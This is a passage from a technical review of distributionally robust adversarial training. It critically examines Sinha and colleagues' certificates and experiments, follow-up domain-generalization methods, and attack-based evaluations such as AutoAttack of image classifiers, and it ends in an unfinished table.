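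$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta; x+z)\,(u^2 - 1)\big],$$

where $u$ is the noise in that direction divided by $\sigma$. This is largest if the loss equals $M$ wherever $u^2 > 1$ and 0 elsewhere, which gives about $0.48M/\sigma^2$. The true constant is therefore about a quarter of the stated one.

The resulting certificate has the same form as that of Sinha and colleagues, but the noise counts as part of the distance. In $d$ dimensions the noise contributes an average squared length of $d\sigma^2$, or about 31 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at $\sigma = 0.1$. Subtracting this from $\rho$ leaves the amount available for deliberate changes. Yang and colleagues prove that their bound is never higher than the certificate of Sinha and colleagues at the same $\rho$, but at that $\rho$ their bound leaves less room for deliberate changes. Their bound also covers only the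 average loss under noise, so it applies only when the model is used with added noise.

These bounds do not show that the guarantee covers the reported experiments. The CIFAR-10 runs mostly used $\sigma = 0.1$ and penalties between 0.25 and 5. Their loss, cross-entropy, has no upper limit, so the lemma applies only if the loss is capped. With a cap of 2.3, the loss of a random guess among ten labels, the lemma as stated requires a penalty of 460. The sharper constant and the curvature of the squared Euclidean cost reduce this to about 56.

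The method still did well in tests. On CIFAR-10, against Euclidean attacks of length 0.92, Yang and colleagues measured 66.9% accuracy, compared with 50.4% for the best other method in the same table. Projected gradient training reached only 0.9%. That is surprisingly low for a method that trains against such attacks, and it makes the comparison less convincing. In a separate test at length 1, a ReLU version reached 64.7% and an ELU version 54.7%, although only ELU satisfies the smoothness condition of Sinha and colleagues.

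More noise lowers the penalty that the guarantee requires. In further runs on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues kept the penalty at 1.16 and increased $\sigma$ from 0.12 to 0.5. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the guarantee with the sharper constant would cover that penalty if the loss were capped at about 1.2, which is high enough for the certified loss to limit the error rate. But accuracy on unaltered images fell from 84.6% to 71.9%, and accuracy under attacks of length 1 fell from 66.9% to 51.4%.

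## Controlled experiments: the same procedure with large and small penalties

Penalised adversarial training uses the same procedure at every penalty $\gamma$, so researchers can lower $\gamma$, keep everything else fixed, and measure what changes. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) tested the method on artificial data and MNIST in *Certifiable Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, the November 2017 draft of their paper. They added larger budgets and comparisons with ∞-norm training in the 2018 conference version, and tests on photographs in the extended version of May 2020.

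### Points in a plane

The smallest experiment uses points drawn from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution and labelled by whether they lie inside or outside a circle of radius 1.41. Sinha and colleagues removed every point at a distance between 1.09 and 1.84 from the centre to leave a gap between the two classes. About 70% of the remaining points belong to the inner class. The researchers trained a network with hidden layers of four and two units, once with ReLU activations and once with ELU. The penalty was 0.5 in the November 2017 draft and 2 in the extended version.

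For each activation, Sinha and colleagues compared penalised adversarial training with ordinary training and with training on fast gradient alterations. Because the inner class is larger, the most damaging alterations tend to push inner points outward, so a robust classifier should place its boundary farther out than an ordinary one. Penalised training moved the boundary farther out than the other two methods with both activations. Its boundary was symmetric about the centre, like the data, with ELU but lopsided with ReLU, which they attribute to the missing guarantee.

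This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the guarantee from the effect of the activation's shape. A ReLU network this small builds its boundary from a few straight segments, so it cannot follow a circle closely however well the inner search works. But ELU alone does not explain the symmetry, because the other two training methods gave asymmetric boundaries. The comparison did not include penalised training of the ELU network at a penalty below the threshold, which might have produced the same symmetric boundary. In Yang and colleagues' noise-based version of the method, ReLU did better than ELU under attack.

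In the 2017 draft, Sinha and colleagues checked that the penalty was large enough for the ELU network by computing second derivatives of the loss at the training points. As in the worked example, passing this check doesn't prove that the penalty is large enough. Because the data were two-dimensional, computing second derivatives on a fine grid around them would have come much closer to a proof.

### MNIST with a penalty of 0.37

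For MNIST, Sinha and colleagues used a network with ELU activations and three convolutional layers, with 8 × 8, 6 × 6 and 5 × 5 filters, followed by a fully connected layer. They set the penalty $\gamma$ to 0.04 times the average Euclidean norm of an image. The average norm is 9.21, so $\gamma \approx 0.37$.

This penalty allows alterations of a realistic size. A misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69. The penalty cancels an increase in loss of that size when the adversary moves the image a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{0.69/0.37} \approx 1.37$, which is about as far as changing every pixel by 0.05 would move it. With a penalty of 985,000, which the weight-based bound required for a similar digit classifier, that distance would be 0.0008.

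The experiment compared ordinary training with four adversarial methods: the penalised method, the fast gradient method, an iterated version of the fast gradient method, and projected gradient training. Every iterative search took 15 gradient steps, in training and in the attacks. To match the methods, Sinha and colleagues trained the penalised model first and computed its achieved budget $\hat\rho_n$, the average squared distance its adversary moved the training images. They then let the other three adversarial methods move each image by at most $\epsilon = \sqrt{\hat\rho_n}$.

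All five models classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly. Under projected gradient attacks in both norms, the four adversarially trained models did better than the ordinary one, and the penalised model did best. The pattern was the same under one-step and iterated fast gradient attacks.

However, this way of matching budgets gives the penalised method the stronger training adversary. Suppose its alterations have length 0.5 for half of the images and 1.5 for the other half. The average squared length is 1.25, so the other methods train with $\epsilon = \sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.12$, and none of their alterations are longer than that. Some of the penalised method's advantage may come from its longer alterations. Running projected gradient training at several values of $\epsilon$ and comparing the best result with the penalised method's would have tested this.

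The size of the advantage is also hard to judge, because Sinha and colleagues report these results only as curves. The error axis is logarithmic and runs from 1% to 100%, so the gap between 1% and 2% looks as large as the gap between 50% and 100%. They report no repeated training runs, which would show how much the curves vary by chance. The attacks were also weak by later standards, taking no more gradient steps than the searches used in training.

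In another test, Sinha and colleagues fixed the attacker's penalty and measured how far the attack moved the test images. The average squared distance differed by orders of magnitude between training methods, and the penalised model had the smallest distances at nearly every penalty. Sinha and colleagues take the small distances as a sign of a more stable loss, with smaller gradients near the images. But the attack is a gradient search, and small gradients can also stop it before it reaches a damaging alteration farther away, so we can't tell from these distances whether a model is robust or just hard to search.

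The altered images are better evidence. Sinha and colleagues took a handwritten 8 and lowered the attacker's penalty until each model misclassified it. The iterated fast gradient model classified it as a 2, the projected gradient model as a 0, and the other three, including the ordinary model, as a 3. Sinha and colleagues judged the penalised model's mistakes reasonable to the human eye, here and in nine other examples, because the alterations had made the image look more like another digit. The alterations that caused the other models' mistakes did this less consistently. This suggests that the penalised model relies more on the shapes people use to recognise digits, although ten examples chosen for display cannot show how often it does.

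### What a check at the training images can show

At the penalty of 0.37, Sinha and colleagues found the inner problem strongly concave for 98% of the training data. Like the check in the plane, this check measures curvature only at the training images, whereas a global bound on $L$ covers every possible input.

The difference is especially large for a good classifier, because its loss is flattest where it is most confident, and it is usually confident on its training images. Take a classifier with two labels that gives the correct one a probability of 99.9%. Suppose that moving the image a distance $t$ in the worst direction changes the score difference by $10t$. The loss is then

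$$\ell(t) = \ln\big(1 + e^{10t - 6.907}\big),$$

and its second derivative is $100\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. The penalty $0.37t^2$ contributes a downward curvature of 0.74 everywhere, so the inner problem is concave wherever the second derivative of the loss is below 0.74.

| Distance moved | Probability of correct label | Second derivative of loss | Loss minus penalty |
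|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.10 | 0.0010 |
| 0.016 | 99.9% | 0.12 | 0.0011 |
| 0.30 | 98.0% | 1.93 | −0.013 |
| 0.69 | 50% | 25 | 0.52 |
| 1.00 | 4.3% | 4.2 | 2.77 |

The image easily passes the check, with a value of 0.10 and a limit of 0.74. But gradient ascent with small steps stops at a tiny local maximum of the adversary's objective, about 0.016 from the image. Farther out, the objective dips slightly and then rises to more than 2,000 times its value at that maximum. The label changes at a distance of 0.69. The second derivative is 250 times as large at the decision boundary as at the image.

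The MNIST network may not have behaved like this, since adversarial training tends to reduce such steep slopes. The example shows only that a search can miss the worst alteration on many images even when the pass rate is 98%. Checking second derivatives along each search path and around its endpoint would have been more informative, though still not a proof.

The check is more conclusive when it fails. The condition has to hold everywhere, so if strong concavity of the inner problem fails at even one training image, the penalty is below the threshold. A failure rate of 2% is about 1,200 of the 60,000 training images, so the run was in the heuristic regime even if the weight-based bound is loose.

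In the 2018 conference version of the paper, Sinha and colleagues present the experiments as verification of their theoretical results. In the extended version, they more accurately call the MNIST run "unprincipled", but an appendix still describes the method as a practical alternative at moderate levels of robustness "where our guarantees hold".

### Lower penalties

Sinha and colleagues repeated the MNIST comparison with the penalty halved to 0.02 times the average norm, or about 0.18. With this smaller penalty, an adversary can move an input 1.94 instead of 1.37 before the penalty offsets a 0.69 increase in loss. They also raised the limits for the competing methods and tested larger attacks, with ∞-norm budgets of up to 0.4.

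At a penalty of 0.18, the inner problem was not strongly concave for over 10% of the data, compared with 2% at 0.37, and the differences between the training methods became less apparent. Losing the guarantee can't explain this change, because there was no guarantee at 0.37 either. The higher failure rate makes the inner search more likely to miss the worst alteration, but it does not show that this is why the advantage shrank. The other methods may have gained more from larger training budgets. Searching again from many starting points at both penalties could separate these explanations. If the stronger search found much higher values only at 0.18, that would suggest the inner search was the cause.

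The same problem affects the certificate that Sinha and colleagues plot for the run at 0.18. They leave out its statistical error term and compare it with the worst-case loss on test images. Because so many images fail the concavity check, gradient ascent may underestimate the surrogate, and the plotted curve may lie below the true bound. The measured worst-case loss may be too low for the same reason, so agreement between the two curves would not confirm either.

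Sinha and colleagues also trained models at many penalties and attacked all of them with the same penalised attack. Models trained at a higher penalty than the attacker's still degraded smoothly. The duality bound predicts this for the loss, because at a fixed $\gamma$ each additional unit of budget raises the bound by only $\gamma$.

At small penalties, lowering the training penalty further brought diminishing gains in accuracy under attack. Sinha and colleagues consider this consistent with their theory, since the inner problem becomes hard to solve at small penalties. But diminishing gains would also be expected if every search succeeded, because once the training adversary is as strong as the test attack, strengthening it further prepares the model for alterations that the test never uses. The diminishing gains therefore do not show at which penalty the search begins to fail.

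In the sweep, robustness changes gradually with the penalty, and no measured result changes abruptly at the threshold where the proof no longer applies. This agrees with the results for the digit classifiers in the previous section, where models trained in the guaranteed regime were no more robust than ordinary ones and the gains appeared only at much smaller penalties.

### Comparisons with ∞-norm training

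Projected gradient training often uses an ∞-norm budget, whereas penalised training uses the squared Euclidean distance. Sinha and colleagues compared the two directly in the 2018 conference version. They measured the largest change the penalised method made to any pixel in each training image, and used the average over all the images as $\epsilon$ for the methods trained in the ∞-norm.

With a small training budget, the penalised method matched the others. With a large budget, the penalised model was more accurate on unaltered images and on imperceptible attacks in both norms, but it did worse than the other adversarially trained models against large attacks, especially in the ∞-norm.

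The matching rule probably explains part of this result. Sinha and colleagues note that Euclidean adversaries tend to concentrate their changes on a subset of the pixels, so their largest pixel changes are relatively large. Suppose an alteration changes 25 pixels by 0.2 each, which gives a Euclidean length of 1. The matched ∞-norm adversary can change all 784 pixels by 0.2, which gives a length of 5.6 and a squared length 31 times as large.

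The models trained in the ∞-norm were therefore trained on much larger alterations. This should make them more resistant to large attacks and somewhat less accurate on unaltered images, whether or not either method has a guarantee. The matching rule favoured the penalised method in the earlier MNIST comparison, but here it gives the competing methods more training against large attacks. Neither comparison separates the effect of the penalty from that of the training adversary's strength.

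Sinha and colleagues also trained the penalised method with the squared ∞-norm as its cost, using the heuristic search for which they have no convergence proof. The results followed similar trends. Both methods now trained in the same norm, so the penalised method did worse against large attacks not just because a Euclidean method was being tested on ∞-norm attacks.

They argue that resistance to large ∞-norm attacks should not count for much, because such attacks can make an image unrecognisable to people. On MNIST, this is true at a budget of 0.5, which lets an adversary turn every image uniformly grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing. At 0.4, though, a white stroke and a black background must still differ in brightness by at least 0.2, and at 0.3 by at least 0.4. People could still read many of these digits, so a classifier that fails on them has a real weakness.

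Sinha and colleagues also suggest that research on large perturbations should look beyond the ∞-norm, for instance to attacks that concentrate on a critical region of the image. They describe how to efficiently train systems that are certifiably secure against large perturbations as an open problem.

### Photographs of dogs

In the extended version, Sinha and colleagues also trained on Stanford Dogs with an adversary that altered the raw pixels. They set the penalty to 1, a value their weight-based bound does not justify.

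A penalty of 1 still allows only small changes if the adversary spreads them evenly. In a photograph with 150,000 values between 0 and 1, the penalty cancels a gain of 0.69 in loss at a Euclidean distance of 0.83. Spread evenly, this is a change of about 0.002 to each value, or half a step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. If the adversary instead concentrates the same distance on 100 values, each changes by 0.083, which could be visible.

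The run on image features described in the previous section used the same dataset and a penalty of $10^5$, well inside the guaranteed regime. Comparing it with the pixel run does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because one adversary alters pixels and the other alters features. A unit of squared distance therefore means something different in each run, and the penalties are not on a common scale. A controlled experiment would train the small classifier on the same features with penalties above and below its bound of 822.5.

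### How the paper's claims narrowed

In the abstract of the November 2017 draft, Sinha and colleagues wrote that they "match or outperform heuristic approaches on supervised and reinforcement learning tasks". The reinforcement learning task was balancing a pole on a cart. In the abstract of the published 2018 paper, they limited the claim: "For imperceptible perturbations, our method matches or outperforms heuristic approaches." They also changed the title from "Certifiable Distributional Robustness" to "Certifying Some Distributional Robustness".

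The conclusion became more cautious in the same way, changing from a claim that the method outperforms less principled forms of adversarial training in the 2017 draft to a claim that it matches or outperforms them in the 2018 text. The new wording fits the experiments added between the two versions, which include the run at half the penalty and the comparisons with ∞-norm training. These are the tests in which the method's advantage shrinks or reverses.

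The narrower claim is easier to defend, but the experiments do not connect its two parts, that the proofs cover small alterations and that the method did well against imperceptible attacks. On MNIST, the alterations that the proofs cover are far smaller than the ones people fail to notice. The weight-based bound limits a useful certificate to distances below about 0.001, while changing every pixel by one brightness step moves an image by 0.11. The true threshold may permit larger distances than the bound does, but the training run behind the claim used a penalty below that threshold.

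### Tests of related methods

The experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, used different methods, data and attacks from the original MNIST comparison, so they do not replicate it. Yang and colleagues reported a large advantage over projected gradient training, while Liu and colleagues' version did slightly worse than it in a regression test. These mixed results are a reason to doubt that the MNIST ranking would hold in other settings. A replication would need to train each method at several budgets, repeat the training with different random starting weights, and report error rates under attacks much stronger than the searches used in training.

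## Tests on changed data and environments

Attacks test a model against changes chosen to make it fail. A model in use also encounters changes that nobody chose, such as fog, a new camera or stronger wind. The worst case in distributional robustness includes these changes too, as long as the changed data stay within the budget $\rho$. The loss on such data is then a lower bound on the worst-case loss, like the loss under attack, but usually a weaker one because nobody picked the change to raise the loss. A classifier that does well in fog may still fail under another change of the same size. But for someone who expects fog, a fog test directly measures the performance they care about, while a certificate helps only if its budget is large enough to include fog.

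### Balancing a pole

The extended version by Sinha and colleagues includes one test of this kind, on a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright by moving left or right. An episode ends when the pole leans too far, when the cart strays too far, or after 400 steps. The agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and updates it after every step. In the robust version, an adversary replaces the next state $\hat s$ with

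$$\arg\min_s \big\{ r(s) + \lambda \max_a Q(s,a) + \gamma\, c(s, \hat s) \big\},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ discounts the future. This is the penalised objective again, with low reward in place of high loss.

Sinha and colleagues trained one agent with this adversary and one without, then tested both with the pole's mass doubled, its length halved, or gravity made five times stronger. The table gives the average episode length over 1,000 trials.

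| Environment | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavy pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Short pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Strong gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Both agents reached the 400-step limit in three easier environments. In the harder ones, the differences between the agents are far larger than the standard errors, which are at most 4.8 steps.

The result is weak evidence about deep networks, because the agent stores its estimates in a table instead of a network. The table has 30 values for the pole's angle and 15 for its angular speed, or 900 numbers for the two actions. Sinha and colleagues also dropped the $Q$ term from the adversary's problem. The reward is $e^{-|\beta|}$ for an angle $\beta$ from the vertical, so the adversary tilts the pole further in the direction it already leans. With a squared-distance cost and a penalty of 5, for example, a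 lean of 0.10 radians becomes 0.18.

This adversary does not depend on what the agent has learned, so the robust agent in effect trains in a fixed simulator where poles fall faster, much as they would under strong gravity. The standard convergence theory for Q-learning covers such a simulator, so the experiment does not test the threshold. The reward has a kink at the vertical, so no penalty satisfies the smoothness condition. The inner problem is still easy because it involves only one angle.

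Sinha and colleagues compare the robust agent only with an ordinary one. They explain that the robust agent's budget changes with its policy, so a fast gradient competitor would have no well-defined $\epsilon$. An agent trained with random nudges, or with varied gravity, would have shown whether the adversary's choice of direction matters. The robust agent also learned faster in the original environment, and they suggest that the adversary encouraged exploration. Some of the robust agent's advantage may therefore come from seeing more of the state space.

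### Altering images in feature space

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, applied the penalised method to deep networks and natural changes in images. Putting a digit on a coloured background changes many pixels but not the digit, so a cost based on pixels treats a harmless change as a huge one. They measured the cost between the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, $g(x)$, instead:

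$$c_\theta(x, x') = \tfrac12\,\|g(x) - g(x')\|^2,$$

with an infinite cost for changing the label. The hope is that images with similar features have the same meaning, even if their pixels differ a lot.

Their procedure also keeps the altered images, whereas Sinha and colleagues use each one for a single update. It works in rounds:

1. Train the network for a while on the current dataset.
2. Sample images from the dataset and alter each by gradient ascent on the loss minus $\gamma c_\theta$.
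3. Add the altered images, with their original labels, to the dataset.

After $K$ rounds, the network trains on everything collected. A later round can start from an image that an earlier round altered, and the penalty applies only to the new movement. Four steps of length 1 in the same direction have a total penalty of 2, while a single move of length 4 would have a penalty of 8. The penalty therefore does not control the distance from the original data the way it does in the proofs.

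For digits, Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST images and tested on four other collections: house numbers (SVHN), MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M), synthetic digits (SYN) and scanned postal digits (USPS). They tried eleven penalties from $10^{-6}$ to $10^4$. The table gives the accuracy for three of these penalties after four rounds.

| Test set | Ordinary | $\gamma = 10^{-6}$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 10^4$ |
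|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3% | 32.8% | 33.5% | 34.0% |
| MNIST-M | 54.8% | 58.8% | 58.4% | 57.9% |
| SYN | 40.6% | 44.3% | 44.1% | 44.3% |
| USPS | 78.9% | 78.4% | 76.8% | 78.1% |
| Average | 50.7% | 53.6% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

The method helped on the three collections that differ most from MNIST and slightly hurt on USPS, which resembles MNIST. Volpi and colleagues attribute the drop on USPS to training for the worst case, which neglects data similar to the training data.

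It is striking that changing the penalty by a factor of ten billion made almost no difference. Their theorems require $\gamma$ to exceed a smoothness constant, which they do not compute for their networks. For a last layer that gives class $j$ the weight vector $w_j$, the stated constant is

$$L(\theta) = 2\,\max_j \|w_j\| \,\sum_j \|w_j\|.$$

With ten vectors of length 1 this is 20, so $\gamma = 1$ would be too small. A sharper calculation gives 1, because the curvature of the loss along any feature direction is the variance of numbers between −1 and 1. So $\gamma = 1$ could be above or below the threshold in feature space, depending on the trained weights.

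Even a penalty above that threshold would not guarantee that the search finds the maximum, because the search changes pixels rather than features. An objective with one peak in feature space can have many in pixel space, since the network that maps pixels to features is nonlinear. Volpi and colleagues claim an efficient search only for smooth losses with a strongly convex cost, with linear networks as their example, and they call their procedure heuristic.

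The results at $10^4$ also do not fit the theory. With weight vectors of length 1, the exact worst alteration moves the features by at most 0.0002 per round. Training on copies altered this little should be nearly the same as ordinary training, as it was for the MNIST classifiers with very large penalties. Yet the average gain was as large as with almost no penalty.

The search may explain this. It takes 15 steps of length 1, and that step length is stable at $\gamma = 10^4$ only if the network shrinks every small pixel change to less than about 1.4% of its size. Otherwise each step overshoots, and the altered images are not the worst ones for any penalty. A control with random alterations and the same amount of training would have shown how much the adversary contributes.

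### Street scenes and a different baseline

Volpi and colleagues also trained networks to label every pixel of synthetic street scenes from the SYNTHIA dataset, using one location and one weather or lighting condition at a time. They ran one round with $\gamma = 1$, a value they call arbitrary, and again saw no strong relation between the penalty and the results. They scored the networks by mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes.

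When they trained on highway scenes and tested on two cities, their method improved the average score by 3.5 to 8.6 points, depending on the training condition. The largest gain came from training on night scenes, where they say ordinary training learns a strong bias toward darkness. But after training on spring scenes from the New York-like city, their method did worse than ordinary training in nine of ten test conditions.

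Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, repeated part of this comparison with the same type of network and the same number of training images. The table gives average scores on the two cities.

| Highway training scenes | Original test: ordinary | Original test: Volpi's method | Repeat: ordinary | Repeat: Volpi's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn | 16.3 | 22.4 | 18.7 | 19.7 |
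| Fog | 15.0 | 19.7 | 27.2 | 28.5 |
| Spring | 16.0 | 23.3 | 35.0 | 36.9 |

The gain from Volpi's method was 4.7 to 7.3 points in the original test but 1.0 to 1.8 in the repeat. For fog and spring, ordinary training scored far higher in the repeat than Volpi's method had in the original test. Differences in sampling or training details may explain this, and they evidently affect the scores more than the adversary does.

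### Making the alterations larger

Qiao and colleagues argued that the feature-space cost keeps the altered images too close to the originals. Their method, M-ADA, therefore rewards the adversary for leaving the training data. It uses an autoencoder $V$, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them, which does this poorly for unfamiliar images. The adversary maximises

$$\ell(\theta; x^+) \;-\; \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|z^+ - z\|^2 \;+\; \beta\,\|x^+ - V(x^+)\|^2,$$

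where $z$ and $z^+$ are the features of the original and altered images. The reward more than doubled the measured distance between the altered and original data, from 0.032 to 0.078.

On the same four digit collections, removing one part of the method at a time gave these average accuracies:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.3% |
| Volpi's method | 54.6% |
| M-ADA without the reward for unfamiliar images | 55.4% |
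| M-ADA without the penalty on feature distance | 58.7% |
| Full M-ADA | 59.5% |

Removing the penalty lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, while removing the reward lowered it by 4.1. The penalty, which is the part of the objective that comes from the proofs, thus contributed little, and most of the gain over Volpi's method came from pushing images farther away. But accuracy fell with more than three sets of altered images and dropped slightly when $\beta$ rose above 2,000.

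Qiao and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as having theoretical guarantees. They cite Sinha and colleagues' result for a large $\alpha$, and argue that the reward preserves smoothness because the autoencoder's parameters are independent of the classifier's. But that independence does not give the inner problem a single peak. If the autoencoder returned the same image for every input, the reward would add an upward curvature of $2\beta$, or 4,000 at the chosen setting, and the penalty would have to outweigh both this and the loss's own curvature. *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (Peng, Qiao and Zhao, 2021) added uncertainty estimates to the method and kept the claim of guarantees.

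Other successors changed the adversary. *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness* (2020) describes one that also tries to make the model's predictions less certain. AdvST, which *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) places in the same line of work, lets the adversary adjust standard image transformations. *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (2025) criticises adversarial examples for often making only localised changes, so changing individual pixels may be too narrow a way to imitate a new environment.

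### Comparisons with ordinary training

In *PEER pressure*, Cho, Hwang and Lee (2025) compared several of these methods on four benchmarks: digits, PACS (training on photographs and testing on art, cartoons and sketches), Office-Home (everyday objects in different styles) and VLCS (photographs from different collections). The comparison included PDEN, another adversarial method; random augmentation, which applies ordinary image transformations at random; and their own method, PEER, which combines random augmentation with averaging the model's weights over the course of training.

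| Training | Digits | PACS | Office-Home | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.3% | 46.4% | 53.9% | 76.9% |
| M-ADA | 59.5% | 51.0% | 53.3% | 73.4% |
| PDEN | 74.8% | 56.1% | 54.3% | 77.4% |
| Random augmentation | 74.0% | 55.6% | 50.0% | 72.4% |
| PEER | 81.1% | 59.4% | 60.6% | 79.1% |

Adversarial augmentation clearly beat ordinary training on digits and PACS. On the other two benchmarks, M-ADA did worse than ordinary training and PDEN gained about half a point. Random augmentation nearly matched PDEN on digits and PACS without any inner maximisation, and PEER had the best average on all four benchmarks. An adversary is therefore not the only way to add useful variety to the training data.

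The ordinary-training baseline on digits is also weak evidence. Its four accuracies match those of Qiao and colleagues to two decimal places, so Cho and colleagues almost certainly reused them instead of tuning ordinary training again.

Fair tuning is difficult when all the training data come from one source. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) explains that validation on the training distribution predicts performance elsewhere poorly, while validation on the test distribution is malpractice. It proposes a separate validation set of heavily transformed training images, and using this set to choose between methods improved accuracy by a relative 15.4%. The choice of when to stop training also matters, because Cho and colleagues found that accuracy on unseen data fluctuates during training with augmentation. On digits, it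 fluctuated about twice as much for PDEN as for random augmentation.

Carefully tuned ordinary training is hard to beat. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that, on several benchmarks, it matches or outperforms prominent methods designed for unseen data. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), a systematic study of motion-sensor data, no alternative training objective significantly outperformed ordinary training overall, and the best average gain was 0.8 percentage points. Both results concern methods for unseen data in general, so they do not establish how adversarial augmentation would compare with an equally well-tuned baseline.

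## Attack tests: how much robustness appears without a proof

Most of the evidence about the heuristic regime comes from attacks on models produced by projected gradient training. That method has no penalty $\gamma$ to raise above a threshold, and there is no proof that its search finds the worst alteration of a deep network's input. Researchers instead rely on robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under attack, and have been trying to lower the published figures since 2017.

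### The original figures

Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier against ∞-norm changes of up to 0.3, and a CIFAR-10 classifier against changes of up to 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale. The MNIST model classified 98.8% of unaltered test images correctly, and the CIFAR-10 model 87.3%. Under the paper's strongest attacks, which had full access to the weights, their accuracy fell to 89.3% and 45.8%. An ordinary MNIST network's accuracy fell to 6.4% under a single fast gradient step.

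The argument that these figures were close to the truth rested on the random restarts described earlier, whose final losses clustered tightly even though the searches had reached many separate peaks in the loss. The alterations they found were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, and the loss dipped along the line between any two of them.

Searches that reach similar losses can still produce different error rates, because a slightly higher loss can be enough to change the model's label for an image near the decision boundary. On MNIST, one search of 40 steps produced an error rate of 6.8%, while 20 searches of 100 steps each produced 10.7%.

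Mądry and colleagues published models for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and invited others to attack them. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) measured the models' accuracy under attack at 88.50% on MNIST and 44.04% on CIFAR-10. These figures are only about 1 and 2 points lower than those in the original paper, though the comparison is not exact because the models' accuracy on unaltered images also differs slightly from what that paper reported.

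Croce and Hein's most effective attack on the MNIST model used no gradients. It reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while their best gradient attack reduced it to 90.57%. This does not contradict Mądry and colleagues, who had conjectured only that other *gradient* attacks would do little better than theirs. It does show that a model can resist gradient attacks better than it resists other attacks.

### A standard attack

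Researchers who propose a defence usually also test it, and a badly chosen step length or loss function can make a weak defence look strong. Croce and Hein therefore combined four searches with fixed settings into one test, AutoAttack:

- a projected gradient search on the usual loss, which starts with long steps and halves them when progress stalls;
- the same search with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of nine wrong labels;
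- FAB, which looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes, keeps those that help, and needs only the model's output scores.

An image counts as a failure if any of the four succeeds.

The second loss corrects a flaw in the first. Suppose a classifier's three highest scores are 10 for the correct label, 8 for the runner-up and 5 for the third. With no other labels in play, the usual loss is 0.13. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the classifier's decisions, but it reduces the loss to about $10^{-87}$. A computer working in ordinary single precision rounds the gradient to zero, and the search never moves. Croce and Hein's alternative divides one score difference by another:

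$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct label and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it equals $-2/5 = -0.4$ both before and after the multiplication. It becomes positive only when the classifier makes a mistake.

The choice of loss matters more than the new step rule. Across 43 models, the new step rule lowered average robust accuracy from 54.84% to 54.00% on the usual loss, and switching to the new loss lowered it further, to 48.53%. One CIFAR-10 model kept 79.67% accuracy under the search with the usual loss, almost as much as on unaltered images, but only 40.22% under all four attacks.

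### How many defences fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, excluding defences that use randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for every model but one, which differed by 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Nine tests of randomised defences also all gave lower figures than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

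Projected gradient training held up well, but some other methods also called adversarial training did not. The table shows five CIFAR-10 models at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Reported | Usual loss only | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.0% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 61.7% | 59.5% |
| Feature-scattering adversarial training | 60.6% | 64.4% | 36.6% |
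| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.1% | 29.4% |

The last three reported higher robust accuracy than projected gradient training but actually had lower. For each, the search on the usual loss roughly reproduces the published figure, but the other attacks cut it by more than 20 points. Their training had made that search fail, but alterations that fool the model still existed.

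Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had described this effect in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences accepted at a single conference and found that seven relied on gradients that misled the attacker. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Projected gradient training was one of the other two defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 further defences whose developers had tried to design suitable attacks. Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 as instructive cases, so the result does not show how often defences fail across the field.

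### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive evaluation uses an attack designed for the defence being tested. AutoAttack is the same for every model, so a defence can defeat it by accident, or because its developers kept whatever scored well against it. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. RobustBench, the leaderboard that grew out of it, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known evaluation has found. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, also excludes some defences, such as randomised ones, because a standard attack can easily overestimate their robustness.

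The two figures differ by 2 to 7 points for four entries that add a component to an existing network. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes a component that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, on the theory that attacks depend on these variations more than correct classification does. Another entry adds a neural differential equation. The table compares each combination with the original network.

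| Added component | Test set | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
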